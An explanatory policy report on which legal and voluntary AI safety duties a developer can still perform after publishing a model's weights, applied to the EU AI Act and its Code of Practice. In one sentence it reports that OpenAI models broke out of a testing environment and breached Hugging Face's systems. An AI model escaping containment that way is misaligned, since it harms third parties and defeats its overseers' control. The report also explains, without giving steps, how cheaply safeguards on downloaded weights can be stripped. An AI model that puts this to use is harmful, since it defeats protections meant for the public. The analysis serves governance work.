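# Which AI safety obligations require a developer to keep control of its model's weights

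## What a developer controls before and after publishing model weights

A large AI model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. The best-known models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hosted, meaning they run on servers that their developers operate or supervise. Users send requests to those servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, likened a model to a helper. Some companies control all of the public's dealings with the helper, while others let people take it home. An open-weight model is not necessarily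 open source, because its developer can publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

Governments and developers have written safety rules for the most capable models. Among other things, these rules require a developer to test and document a model, guard it against theft, watch for misuse, correct faults and sometimes withdraw it. Some of these duties require access to the model, but once a developer publishes the weights, it has no access to the copies on other people's machines. How many duties this affects depends on which kinds of control the developer loses by publishing and which it keeps.

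### Degrees of access

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, describes a spectrum of openness in its guidance *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024). The spectrum runs from fully proprietary systems, through models that outsiders can reach only by an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers), to releases that include all the weights and the training data.

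Near the closed end of the release spectrum, developers give access only to users they have vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of large US companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through its Project Glasswing. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, to selected customers of its Daybreak programme. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of WIRED reporting, the companies want to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before such abilities become widely available. The next most open option is ordinary hosted access, which lets anyone with an account use the model within the developer's terms.

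A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first grant partial access, watch for uses it did not expect, and adjust its safeguards or release plan. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this staged deployment in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Publishing the weights is the only step the developer cannot reverse.

The research group Epoch AI's table of models separates open weights for unrestricted use from open weights with restricted use, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B. A restrictive licence gives the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks its terms, if the developer learns of the breach. It does not let the developer see or stop a copy, so it gives the developer no more control over the weights than an unrestricted licence does.

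Not everyone who may download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end NVIDIA chips at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many users of models that size rent machines or use a hosting company instead. This barrier is temporary. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Until then, access to the largest models depends on price rather than on the developer.

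### The parts of developer control

Developer control is the ability to see how people use a model and to change or stop the copies in use. It depends on five things, and publishing the weights affects each one differently.

| Part of control | What it gives the developer | What publication does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the only copies | The decision on who gets the model at all | Ends it permanently for the published version |
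| Running the servers | Sight of requests and answers, and the chance to filter them | Ends it for downloaded copies; it remains for the developer's own hosted service |
| Knowing the users | The ability to vet, refuse and ban customers | Ends it for people who run their own copy; it remains for hosted customers |
| Pushing an update | Replacement of a faulty version for everyone at once | Leaves the developer able to offer a new version, which holders may ignore |
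| Switching the model off | Withdrawal from all users | Leaves the developer able to close its own service and download page; existing copies keep working |

The other four depend on the first. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that developers who publish weights can no longer see or control what users do with them, and cannot take back access. Deleting the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does little because people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server from which the files could be deleted.

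Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how publishing weights limits a developer's ability to fix a model. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and a warning, but everyone with a copy would have decided for themselves whether to act on them.

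A developer that hosts its model can both monitor users and block them. According to CBS News, Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, partly because the company's models run on a system it oversees. Solaiman and colleagues write that the operator of a hosted model can authenticate users, limit how fast they send requests and cut them off, while outsiders can monitor models on a user's own hardware less well or not at all.

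A developer that controls its model's weights may still fail to act in time. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, an episode that Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) discussed alongside the debate over open weights. OpenAI controlled the models and still did not prevent the breach, but it could stop the agents once it noticed. No developer can do that for a model running on other people's machines.

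Publication also weakens the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Users who download the weights can remove the built-in safeguards and run the model without the filters. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes such removal as quick and cheap, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models whose makers have disabled the safeguards. They say a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort, so protective training can at most make removal laborious. Users also talk hosted models out of their refusals, but there the developer can spot the trick and block it for everyone. The safeguards in a model's weights at publication are therefore weak evidence about the copies in use a month later.

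After publishing a model's weights, a developer still has its own copy to test, its records, its staff and a public address where people can report faults. It can warn users, publish a better version, and sign its files cryptographically so that recipients can check for alterations. It can also keep selling hosted access to the published model, as several Chinese developers do. Epoch AI's table lists DeepSeek-V3.2 through both DeepSeek's own service and Fireworks, an unrelated hosting company, and GLM-4.7 through both its maker Z.ai and Together, another host. Such a developer has full control over its own service, where it can fix problems quickly and study misuse, which may well resemble misuse elsewhere. But a customer it bans can download the weights or sign up with another host.

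Once weights are published, whoever runs a copy controls it. Fireworks can filter requests and ban customers on its servers, as any developer hosting its own model can. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA from October 2026 starts from this point. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies warn that organisations running open-weight models themselves may have to supply the safety and security controls a provider would otherwise handle. Safeguards that the provider runs "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

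The paper first recommends that an organisation verify by cryptographic signature that it has the files the developer published. It should record an unsigned model as an open risk, because testing a model's behaviour cannot establish where it came from or who altered it before it arrived. After deployment, the organisation should watch for new variants, new forms of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. It should also keep controls around the model that it can change quickly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, access limits and human oversight, because retraining and redistributing weights may be too slow to respond to a new threat. The paper sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. On 1 December, NVIDIA followed it with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and others for measuring and reducing such risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's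 *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

This advice is voluntary and meant for businesses that want to behave well, so it does nothing about a person who downloads a model to misuse it. Both companies also have a commercial interest in open-weight models, which customers run on Microsoft's cloud and NVIDIA's chips. But they agree with sceptics of open release about how little control a developer keeps. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, concedes that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer’s control". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent critic of frontier open-weight releases, also argues from the premise that nobody can revoke or update published weights. The two sides disagree about what burden this puts on developers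 and what the law should do about it.

### Three families of rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the provider shows otherwise. The European Commission can also add models below that figure. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some duties, unless it is a systemic-risk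 model.

California was the first US state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, including any computing the developer later uses to modify it. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has used the same two thresholds since it was amended in 2026.

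A developer's safety framework applies only to that developer. The thresholds in these frameworks depend on what a model can do, such as whether it could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, not on computing operations or revenue. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. A company decides when its framework takes effect and can rewrite it, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

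### Who publishes open-weight models, and how far they trail

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Hedlin's opinion piece *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), which argues for more American ones, names GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American companies have been catching up in the number of models they release. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all have open-weight models alongside their hosted ones. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection released new models for business use in October 2026. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Companies decide whether to publish weights model by model. Alibaba, for example, publishes some Qwen models and keeps others, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind its own interface.

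The lag between open-weight models and the best hosted ones matters because it is roughly the time between a developer first offering an ability under its own control and someone releasing a comparable ability in a model that nobody controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available hosted model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Its score is fixed, so its lag grows by a day each day. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends on whether someone measures it just after a release or just before the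 next.

Estimates of the open-weight lag are steadier when averaged over several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months in October 2025, and four months in May 2026 for the period since January. The lag is longer for computer attack skills. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, and the UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July. A test by the evaluation company Vals, which WIRED reported in November, found a smaller difference. In simulated company networks, a restricted-access OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%, though in the harder of two scenarios the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

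The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with those on tests whose questions are private, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also notes that developers may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American developers make it harder to train on their models' outputs. The December figure for Kimi does not yet bear out that forecast.

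The two sets of laws may not fully cover these models, despite the models' abilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, all below the EU threshold and far below the American one. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which exceeds the EU threshold but not the American one. Epoch AI's table has no figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, and it predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo. Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI all have revenue far above 500 million dollars, so the size of the training run determines whether their open-weight releases count as frontier models under the state laws.

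## How to tell whether an obligation needs control of the weights

When a safety rule covers an open-weight model, the developer has to work out which duties it can still perform after publishing the weights. The obvious approach is to sort the duties by date, assuming that the developer can perform only those that fall before release.

Whether an obligation applies before or after release doesn't determine whether it requires control of the weights. After publishing its weights, a developer can still review its safety framework every year, run new tests on its own copy and report accidents it hears about, because none of this requires control over other people's copies. Meanwhile, some rules that apply before release forbid it unless the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer may be able to meet such a rule only by relying on filters, bans and the option of withdrawing the model, all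 of which it gives up for the copies people download. Sorting the obligations therefore takes four groups rather than two.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar exercise for voluntary practice. They took an existing risk framework, identified the steps that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and proposed substitutes that work without that power. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. Z.ai publishes weights, so it has an interest in finding that substitutes exist. Anyone reading a law also has to check what its wording requires, because a sensible substitute may not satisfy it.

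### The four questions

Rules often pack several duties into one sentence. "Assess, reduce and report serious risks" contains three, and each may belong to a different class, so the reader should separate them before starting. For each duty, the reader then asks:

1. When must the developer perform it: before or at release, or afterwards?
2. If afterwards, does the developer need only information, staff and records, or does it need power over the copies in use?
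3. Does the text carry a control qualifier, meaning words that limit the duty to models or weights the developer still controls?
4. Does the clause make release depend on a level of risk that only later control could secure?

A duty is a release-time obligation if the developer can perform it in full before or at release. Such an obligation may recur, as when a developer must test each new version before publishing it.

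One way to test a duty that lasts after release is to ask whether the developer could still perform it if every copy in use belonged to a stranger who ignored its messages and never installed an update. The developer would still have its own copy of the weights, its staff, its records and any reports from the public. If those are enough, the duty is a continuing obligation without control. If the duty needs the stranger's cooperation, it is a control-dependent obligation, which only someone who can see, change or stop the copies in use can perform. For a published model, that may be a hosting company. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring of use to move to hosting companies and the sites that distribute weights, but a law that places the duty on the developer alone does not apply to them.

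A control qualifier limits a duty to copies of the model that the developer controls. For example, a duty to stop dangerous use of "any model the developer hosts" requires control over the copies, but the developer has that control wherever the duty applies. If the developer publishes the weights, it can still meet the duty, though the duty covers only the copies it hosts and gives no protection against the others. The phrases "unreleased weights" and "systems it operates" also limit a duty in this way. The qualifying words may be in a list of definitions, pages away from the duty.

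The question about risk is meant to identify release conditions, which allow release only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Checking such a condition means forecasting what people will do with the model after release, even though the developer does the check beforehand, as with a release-time obligation. In that forecast, a developer that hosts its model can count on its filters and its power to ban users, while one that publishes the weights can count only on protections that will keep working once other people have the weights. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish advanced open-weight models only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks effectively.

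A developer can always comply with a release condition by keeping the weights private, so the burden falls on the decision to publish. With a control-dependent obligation, a developer can publish the weights lawfully and then find that it cannot do what the rule requires.

### Six invented clauses

The wording in this table is invented. Four of the clauses are plain examples of the classes, and the last two are hard cases.

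| Short name | Wording | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Testing clause | Before publishing a model, the developer shall test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and shall publish the results. | Release-time obligation |
| Review clause | The developer shall review its safety framework every year and publish any changes. | Continuing obligation without control |
| Shutdown clause | If the developer learns that a model is dangerous, it shall stop all use of the model within 72 hours. | Control-dependent obligation |
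| Risk clause | The developer shall not release a model unless the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable. | Release condition |
| Monitoring clause | The developer shall monitor for misuse of the model. | Continuing obligation without control, on the better reading |
| Mitigation clause | The developer shall keep its mitigations effective for as long as people use the model. | Control-dependent obligation for published copies |

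The testing clause is the easiest to sort. A developer can meet it without keeping control of the weights, because it tests its own copy before release and the clause sets no level of risk that the model must stay below. A bad result would have to go into the report, but it would not block the release. A developer that can do this testing may still not do it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation practices for open-weight models, which were not legal duties, and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices checked, and most met none.

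The review clause lasts for years but requires only staff and records. New risk assessments don't require control of the weights either. The developer can retest its own copy whenever testing methods improve, and it can remove that copy's safeguards to find out what a hostile user could get from the model. The same is true of a duty to report known incidents, because it covers only those the developer has learnt about. A duty to report every incident would require the developer to see how every copy is used.

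The shutdown clause fails the test of the uncooperative stranger. If the clause added the words "on services it operates", the developer could comply by closing its own service within 72 hours, but everyone with a downloaded copy could still run the model.

Whether a developer can satisfy the risk clause depends on the model as well as the wording. Suppose tests show that a model without its safeguards would give a novice serious help with a pathogen. A developer hosting that model might still judge the remaining risk acceptable because it can filter requests and ban people. Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues write, safety training is the only protection left, so the remaining risk depends on whether that training survives further training by someone else. Casper and colleagues report that even the best tamper-resistant methods currently withstand only several hundred steps of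 hostile training when people other than their inventors attack them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A developer can avoid this problem by never giving the model the dangerous ability. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a document. A weak or well-filtered model may therefore satisfy the risk clause with open weights, while a stronger model satisfies it only if it stays on the developer's servers.

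### The two hard cases

The monitoring clause is hard to sort because "monitor" can mean very different kinds of work. Logs of what people ask a model are the most direct evidence of misuse, and only whoever runs the servers has them. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring broadly enough to include any tracking or gathering of information. Under that definition, a developer without access to the logs can still do a lot of monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, checking altered versions that people post publicly, and sharing early warnings with other companies.

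*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, identifies two further places to look after download: the sites where models circulate and the images the models produce. Researchers have identified malicious models from the sample images uploaded with them. A required download form can record who obtained a model, but it does not let the developer control what they do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the evidence, describes ways to trace a model's origin, using watermarks hidden in the weights or tests of whether one model descends from another. These methods need a model or an output to examine, so they miss someone who runs a copy privately and shows nobody the results.

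The monitoring clause is better read as a continuing obligation that does not require control of the weights. It requires an activity without specifying a result, and a developer that follows public reports and checks altered versions of its model is monitoring for misuse. A duty to "detect all misuse" or "inspect users' requests" would require control. A serious objection to this reading is that the most dangerous misuse is also the least visible, and Tse and colleagues concede that indirect methods do not close this gap. A regulator could decide that monitoring with no chance of noticing a careful attacker does not count as monitoring under the law.

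The mitigation clause does set a result, because the mitigations must stay effective. A developer can keep filters on its own servers effective, but it cannot do the same for safeguards on published weights. Holders can remove those safeguards and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, the developer cannot guarantee that holders will adopt an update. The duty is therefore control-dependent for published copies.

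A developer could try to avoid this by arguing that "its mitigations" means only the measures it operates itself, so the word "its" limits the obligation to what the developer controls. This argument is weak because the developer also designed and trained the safeguards inside the weights. The developer could more plausibly argue that the clause requires it to choose protections before release that will last afterwards. But a developer with no such protections would then have to keep the weights private, so the clause would set a condition on release without mentioning it.

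### Common sorting mistakes

Not every lasting duty requires control of the weights. If a duty requires a developer to rerun a test every day for ten years, the developer can do so on its own copy of the model without access to anyone else's. Words such as "ongoing" and "throughout the model's life" specify only how long a duty lasts or how often the developer must act. Even the frequency may be unclear. At workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

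Monitoring includes different activities, and some, such as tracking public information, do not require control of the weights. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that laws requiring monitoring or control put a disproportionate burden on open-weight developers, who cannot see or control what others do with their models. He is right that these developers cannot log downstream use, and that limits on requests and access stop working when people run a model themselves. But he does not separate these measures from monitoring that relies on public information, so his argument covers more duties than his evidence supports.

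Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds, which differ in whether they need control of the weights. Security monitoring includes looking for newly discovered weaknesses, which a developer can do on its own copy. Only whoever runs the servers can tell whether a service stays available or see full records of how people interact with the model on it. Effects on society fall somewhere between, since researchers can study them from public evidence, but Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models among the things that are hard to capture.

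De Gregorio also objects that guarding unreleased weights does nothing about the risks after a developer publishes them. That is true, but the four questions are only for determining whether a developer can perform a duty, not whether the duty reduces risk. A developer that guards its weights until it publishes them has fully complied with a duty to guard unreleased weights.

Readers also mistake a duty to describe a practice for a duty to have it. If a rule requires developers to publish how they monitor for misuse, a developer of open-weight models can comply by truthfully writing that it follows public reports and cannot see what happens on other people's machines. But if the law also requires the developer to follow what it publishes, as California's does, each promise in the document becomes a duty, and the reader has to judge from the promise's wording whether it requires control of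 the weights.

Company documents often mix descriptions with promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only partial credit for an appendix listing "potential safeguards" for models at its High capability level, because OpenAI did not commit to using them. The same appendix also sets a release condition, that such models must have sufficient safeguards before deployment.

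A developer that releases a model's weights still controls any version it hosts itself. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a download ends the developer's powers only "with respect to that copy". The developer must therefore still perform duties that depend on control for its hosted customers, even if it cannot perform them for downloaded copies. Closing the hosted service does not withdraw the model, because downloaded copies can remain in use.

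The timing of publication matters for the same reason. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and offered it through an API, and finally published the full weights, as Tse and colleagues describe. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could have performed every duty in the table, including a shutdown within 72 hours.

### Where careful readers still disagree

Two readers who avoid all of these mistakes may still reach different answers if they disagree about what "the model" covers. If it includes versions that other people have retrained, a duty to correct faults in the model extends to copies the developer has never seen. If it means only the files the developer published, the developer can fulfill the duty by publishing corrected files. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as an open question.

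Words like "reasonable" and "as far as technically feasible" are another source of disagreement, because they can be mistaken for control qualifiers. They may excuse a developer from stopping copies it cannot reach, but they don't mention control, and what counts as feasible can change. If someone found a dependable way to disable published copies remotely, a developer might have to use it under a feasibility clause, while a clause about "models it hosts" would still not cover those copies. It is safer to classify the duty as control-dependent and record the feasibility wording beside it as a possible defence.

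Readers who agree on what a release condition means may still disagree about whether a model meets it. One may consider a model acceptable because it adds little to what people can already do with cheap existing tools, a comparison that Tse and colleagues recommend. Another may reply that each release can pass this test while the total risk keeps growing, a danger that Tse and colleagues also acknowledge. It is also uncertain how durable safeguards are, and the same paper advises developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

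Rao and colleagues' study is a useful model for such cases. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops using a codebook that gave a definition and sample quotations for each category, and they acknowledged that the categories overlapped. Two people sorting legal duties could likewise work separately, compare results and keep both answers where they cannot agree. For each disputed duty, they should record the exact wording and date of the text, the class each person chose, the reading that led to it, and what would settle the matter. They should make separate entries for hosted and downloaded copies when the answers differ. For the monitoring clause, the entry for downloaded copies would list the duty as a continuing obligation without control, or as control-dependent if "monitor" means inspecting users' requests, and would note that guidance from the regulator on what counts as monitoring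 would decide between them.

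## Sorting the EU obligations for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act sets out most of its duties for general-purpose models in two articles. Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, including to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" that may come from the model's use. Neither article deals with copies of a model that other people hold.

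Two longer documents supply the detail. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Providers of systemic-risk models can choose to sign it to show that they comply with Article 55, though following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the European Commission's interpretation of the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

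The Commission's guidelines affect the sorting mainly by defining a model's lifecycle, which begins with the main training run and includes the time when people are using the model. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, so a duty under Article 55 doesn't end at release merely because the provider no longer controls the released copies.

### The duties and their classes

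The table sorts the duties for a model whose weights anyone can download. A clause has two rows if it contains duties of different classes.

| Provision | Duty | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Continuing obligation without control | Needs only the provider's records |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Inform companies that build on the model | Continuing obligation without control | The provider can publish or send the information |
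| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a copyright policy | Continuing obligation without control | Mainly governs how the provider collects data |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | Release-time obligation | The provider knows the content before release |
| Article 53(3) | Cooperate with the authorities | Continuing obligation without control | Needs staff and information |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attack | Continuing obligation without control | The provider tests its own copy |
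| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess systemic risks | Continuing obligation without control | Tests and public evidence are enough |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Mitigate systemic risks | Control-dependent obligation for published copies | Covers risks from other people's use |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track and report serious incidents | Continuing obligation without control | Covers information the provider can gather |
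| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack | Release-time obligation, on the code's reading | Nobody needs to steal files they can download |
| Commitment 1 | Adopt, follow and update a safety framework | Continuing obligation without control | Needs staff and records |
| Commitment 2 | Identify systemic risks | Continuing obligation without control | Needs research and judgement |
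| Commitment 3 | Analyse the risks and monitor the model | Continuing obligation without control, on the better reading | Most of the listed methods work without logs |
| Commitment 4 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Release condition | Requires a forecast of risk after release |
| Commitment 4 | Withdraw or recall the model if necessary | Control-dependent obligation for published copies | Other people hold the files |
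| Commitment 5 | Keep appropriate safety mitigations in place | Control-dependent obligation for published copies | Holders can remove safeguards and refuse updates |
| Commitment 6 | Protect the weights from theft | Release-time obligation, with a control qualifier | Ends when the weights are public |
| Commitment 7 | Report to the AI Office and update the report | Continuing obligation without control | Needs tests, records and public evidence |
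| Commitment 8 | Assign responsibility and resources | Continuing obligation without control | Concerns the company's own organisation |
| Commitment 9 | Track and report serious incidents | Continuing obligation without control | Based on what the provider knows |
| Commitment 10 | Keep records and publish summaries | Continuing obligation without control | Needs records |

The count comes out as follows.

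| Class | Articles 53 and 55 | Ten commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Release-time obligation | 2 | 1 |
| Continuing obligation without control | 7 | 7 |
| Control-dependent obligation | 1 | 2 |
| Release condition | 0 | 1 |
| Total duties | 10 | 11 |

Adding the two columns together would count some duties twice, because the code mostly spells out how to meet Article 55. The totals also depend on how a reader splits the clauses, and they count a duty to keep records the same as a duty to recall a model. They do show that a provider can perform most of these duties after publishing its weights. The few it can't perform all concern reducing risk in copies already released.

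### What the open-source exemption removes

Article 53(2) exempts a model from the two documentation duties if it is released under a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026). The Commission adds that providers based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there for such a model. Providers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open weights reveal little about the training data or how the provider respected copyright.

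The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and a clause requiring companies to negotiate a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users does too. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, and it lets providers verify users for security reasons. The provider can't charge for the model or offer it only on its own paid website, but it may sell optional services alongside the free files. A company that publishes its weights and also sells hosted access can keep the exemption.

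None of the duties that open models are exempt from requires control of the weights. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights and usage information already provides transparency. It does not argue that documentation is harder for open-weight developers. A provider whose open model has systemic risk loses the exemption, but it can do the additional paperwork as well as any other provider.

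Zacherl, a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, runs an unofficial site with the code's full text (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*). Under the Transparency chapter, signatories keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, and they normally answer requests from companies building on the model within 14 days.

One copyright measure comes closer to requiring control. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must use technical protections against infringing outputs and prohibit infringing uses in their terms or documentation, including for open-source models. A provider can prohibit uses in writing without controlling the weights, but according to the overview, the technical protections must also remain effective in other companies' products, which a provider couldn't guarantee for downloaded weights. Because the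 overview is a summary rather than the legal text, it is weak evidence for moving the copyright duty into another class.

Article 55 doesn't cover several of the best-known open-weight models because they fall below the Act's computing threshold. The Commission counts the main training run, later training, and most computing used to generate private synthetic data toward that threshold. If a developer distills a model, meaning it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the Commission doesn't count the computing that went into the larger model. A capable distilled model can therefore remain below the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider can't avoid Article 55 by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add.

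### Monitoring a model that anyone can download

Measure 3.5 of the code requires "appropriate post-market monitoring". Signatories must gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects, and use it to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, needs an update. The wording resembles the invented monitoring clause, but the code also gives eleven example methods, which signatories must consider without having to use them all.

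Eight of the eleven work for a downloadable model. They are collecting user feedback, opening reporting channels, providing incident forms, paying people who find flaws, setting up community tests, talking to affected groups, supporting outside research, and watching software repositories, malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. The ninth, logging and analysing inputs and outputs, mostly depends on the developer running the servers, although a watermark may help to trace some outputs. The tenth is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and a developer can learn of some breaches from public reports but cannot search for them systematically.

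The eleventh method covers features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning, but only in models whose weights are not available for download. Signatories that build their own model into a system they provide must also monitor the model there. A company that publishes a model's weights and runs a chatbot on the model must therefore monitor the chatbot, but the measure does not require it to read requests that people send to copies on their own machines.

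The table therefore lists monitoring as an obligation that continues without control of the weights. The word "appropriate" leaves some doubt, because the code's glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could decide that a feedback form and checks of public forums aren't suitable for a model with dangerous abilities. It would then have to name something better that the developer can do, such as funding outside research on modified versions.

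The code defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market", but doesn't say whose supply counts. If only the developer's does, a company could end its duty by deleting its download page, even while other sites still offered the files. The duty could instead continue for as long as anyone supplies the model in the EU. The second reading fits the code better, since signatories agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating risk.

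Publishing the weights helps a signatory meet one part of the measure. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and the code accepts downloadable weights as a way to do this. But evaluators also need the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful and never refuse. A developer that publishes only the safeguarded version must still arrange access to the less restricted one, if it exists. The access requirement does not apply to a model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model.

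### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 is the clearest release condition in the EU rules. Signatories may proceed with developing, supplying or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, signatories must first take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". The code's glossary defines use as use by the signatory "or other actors", so the decision also covers what others will do with the weights.

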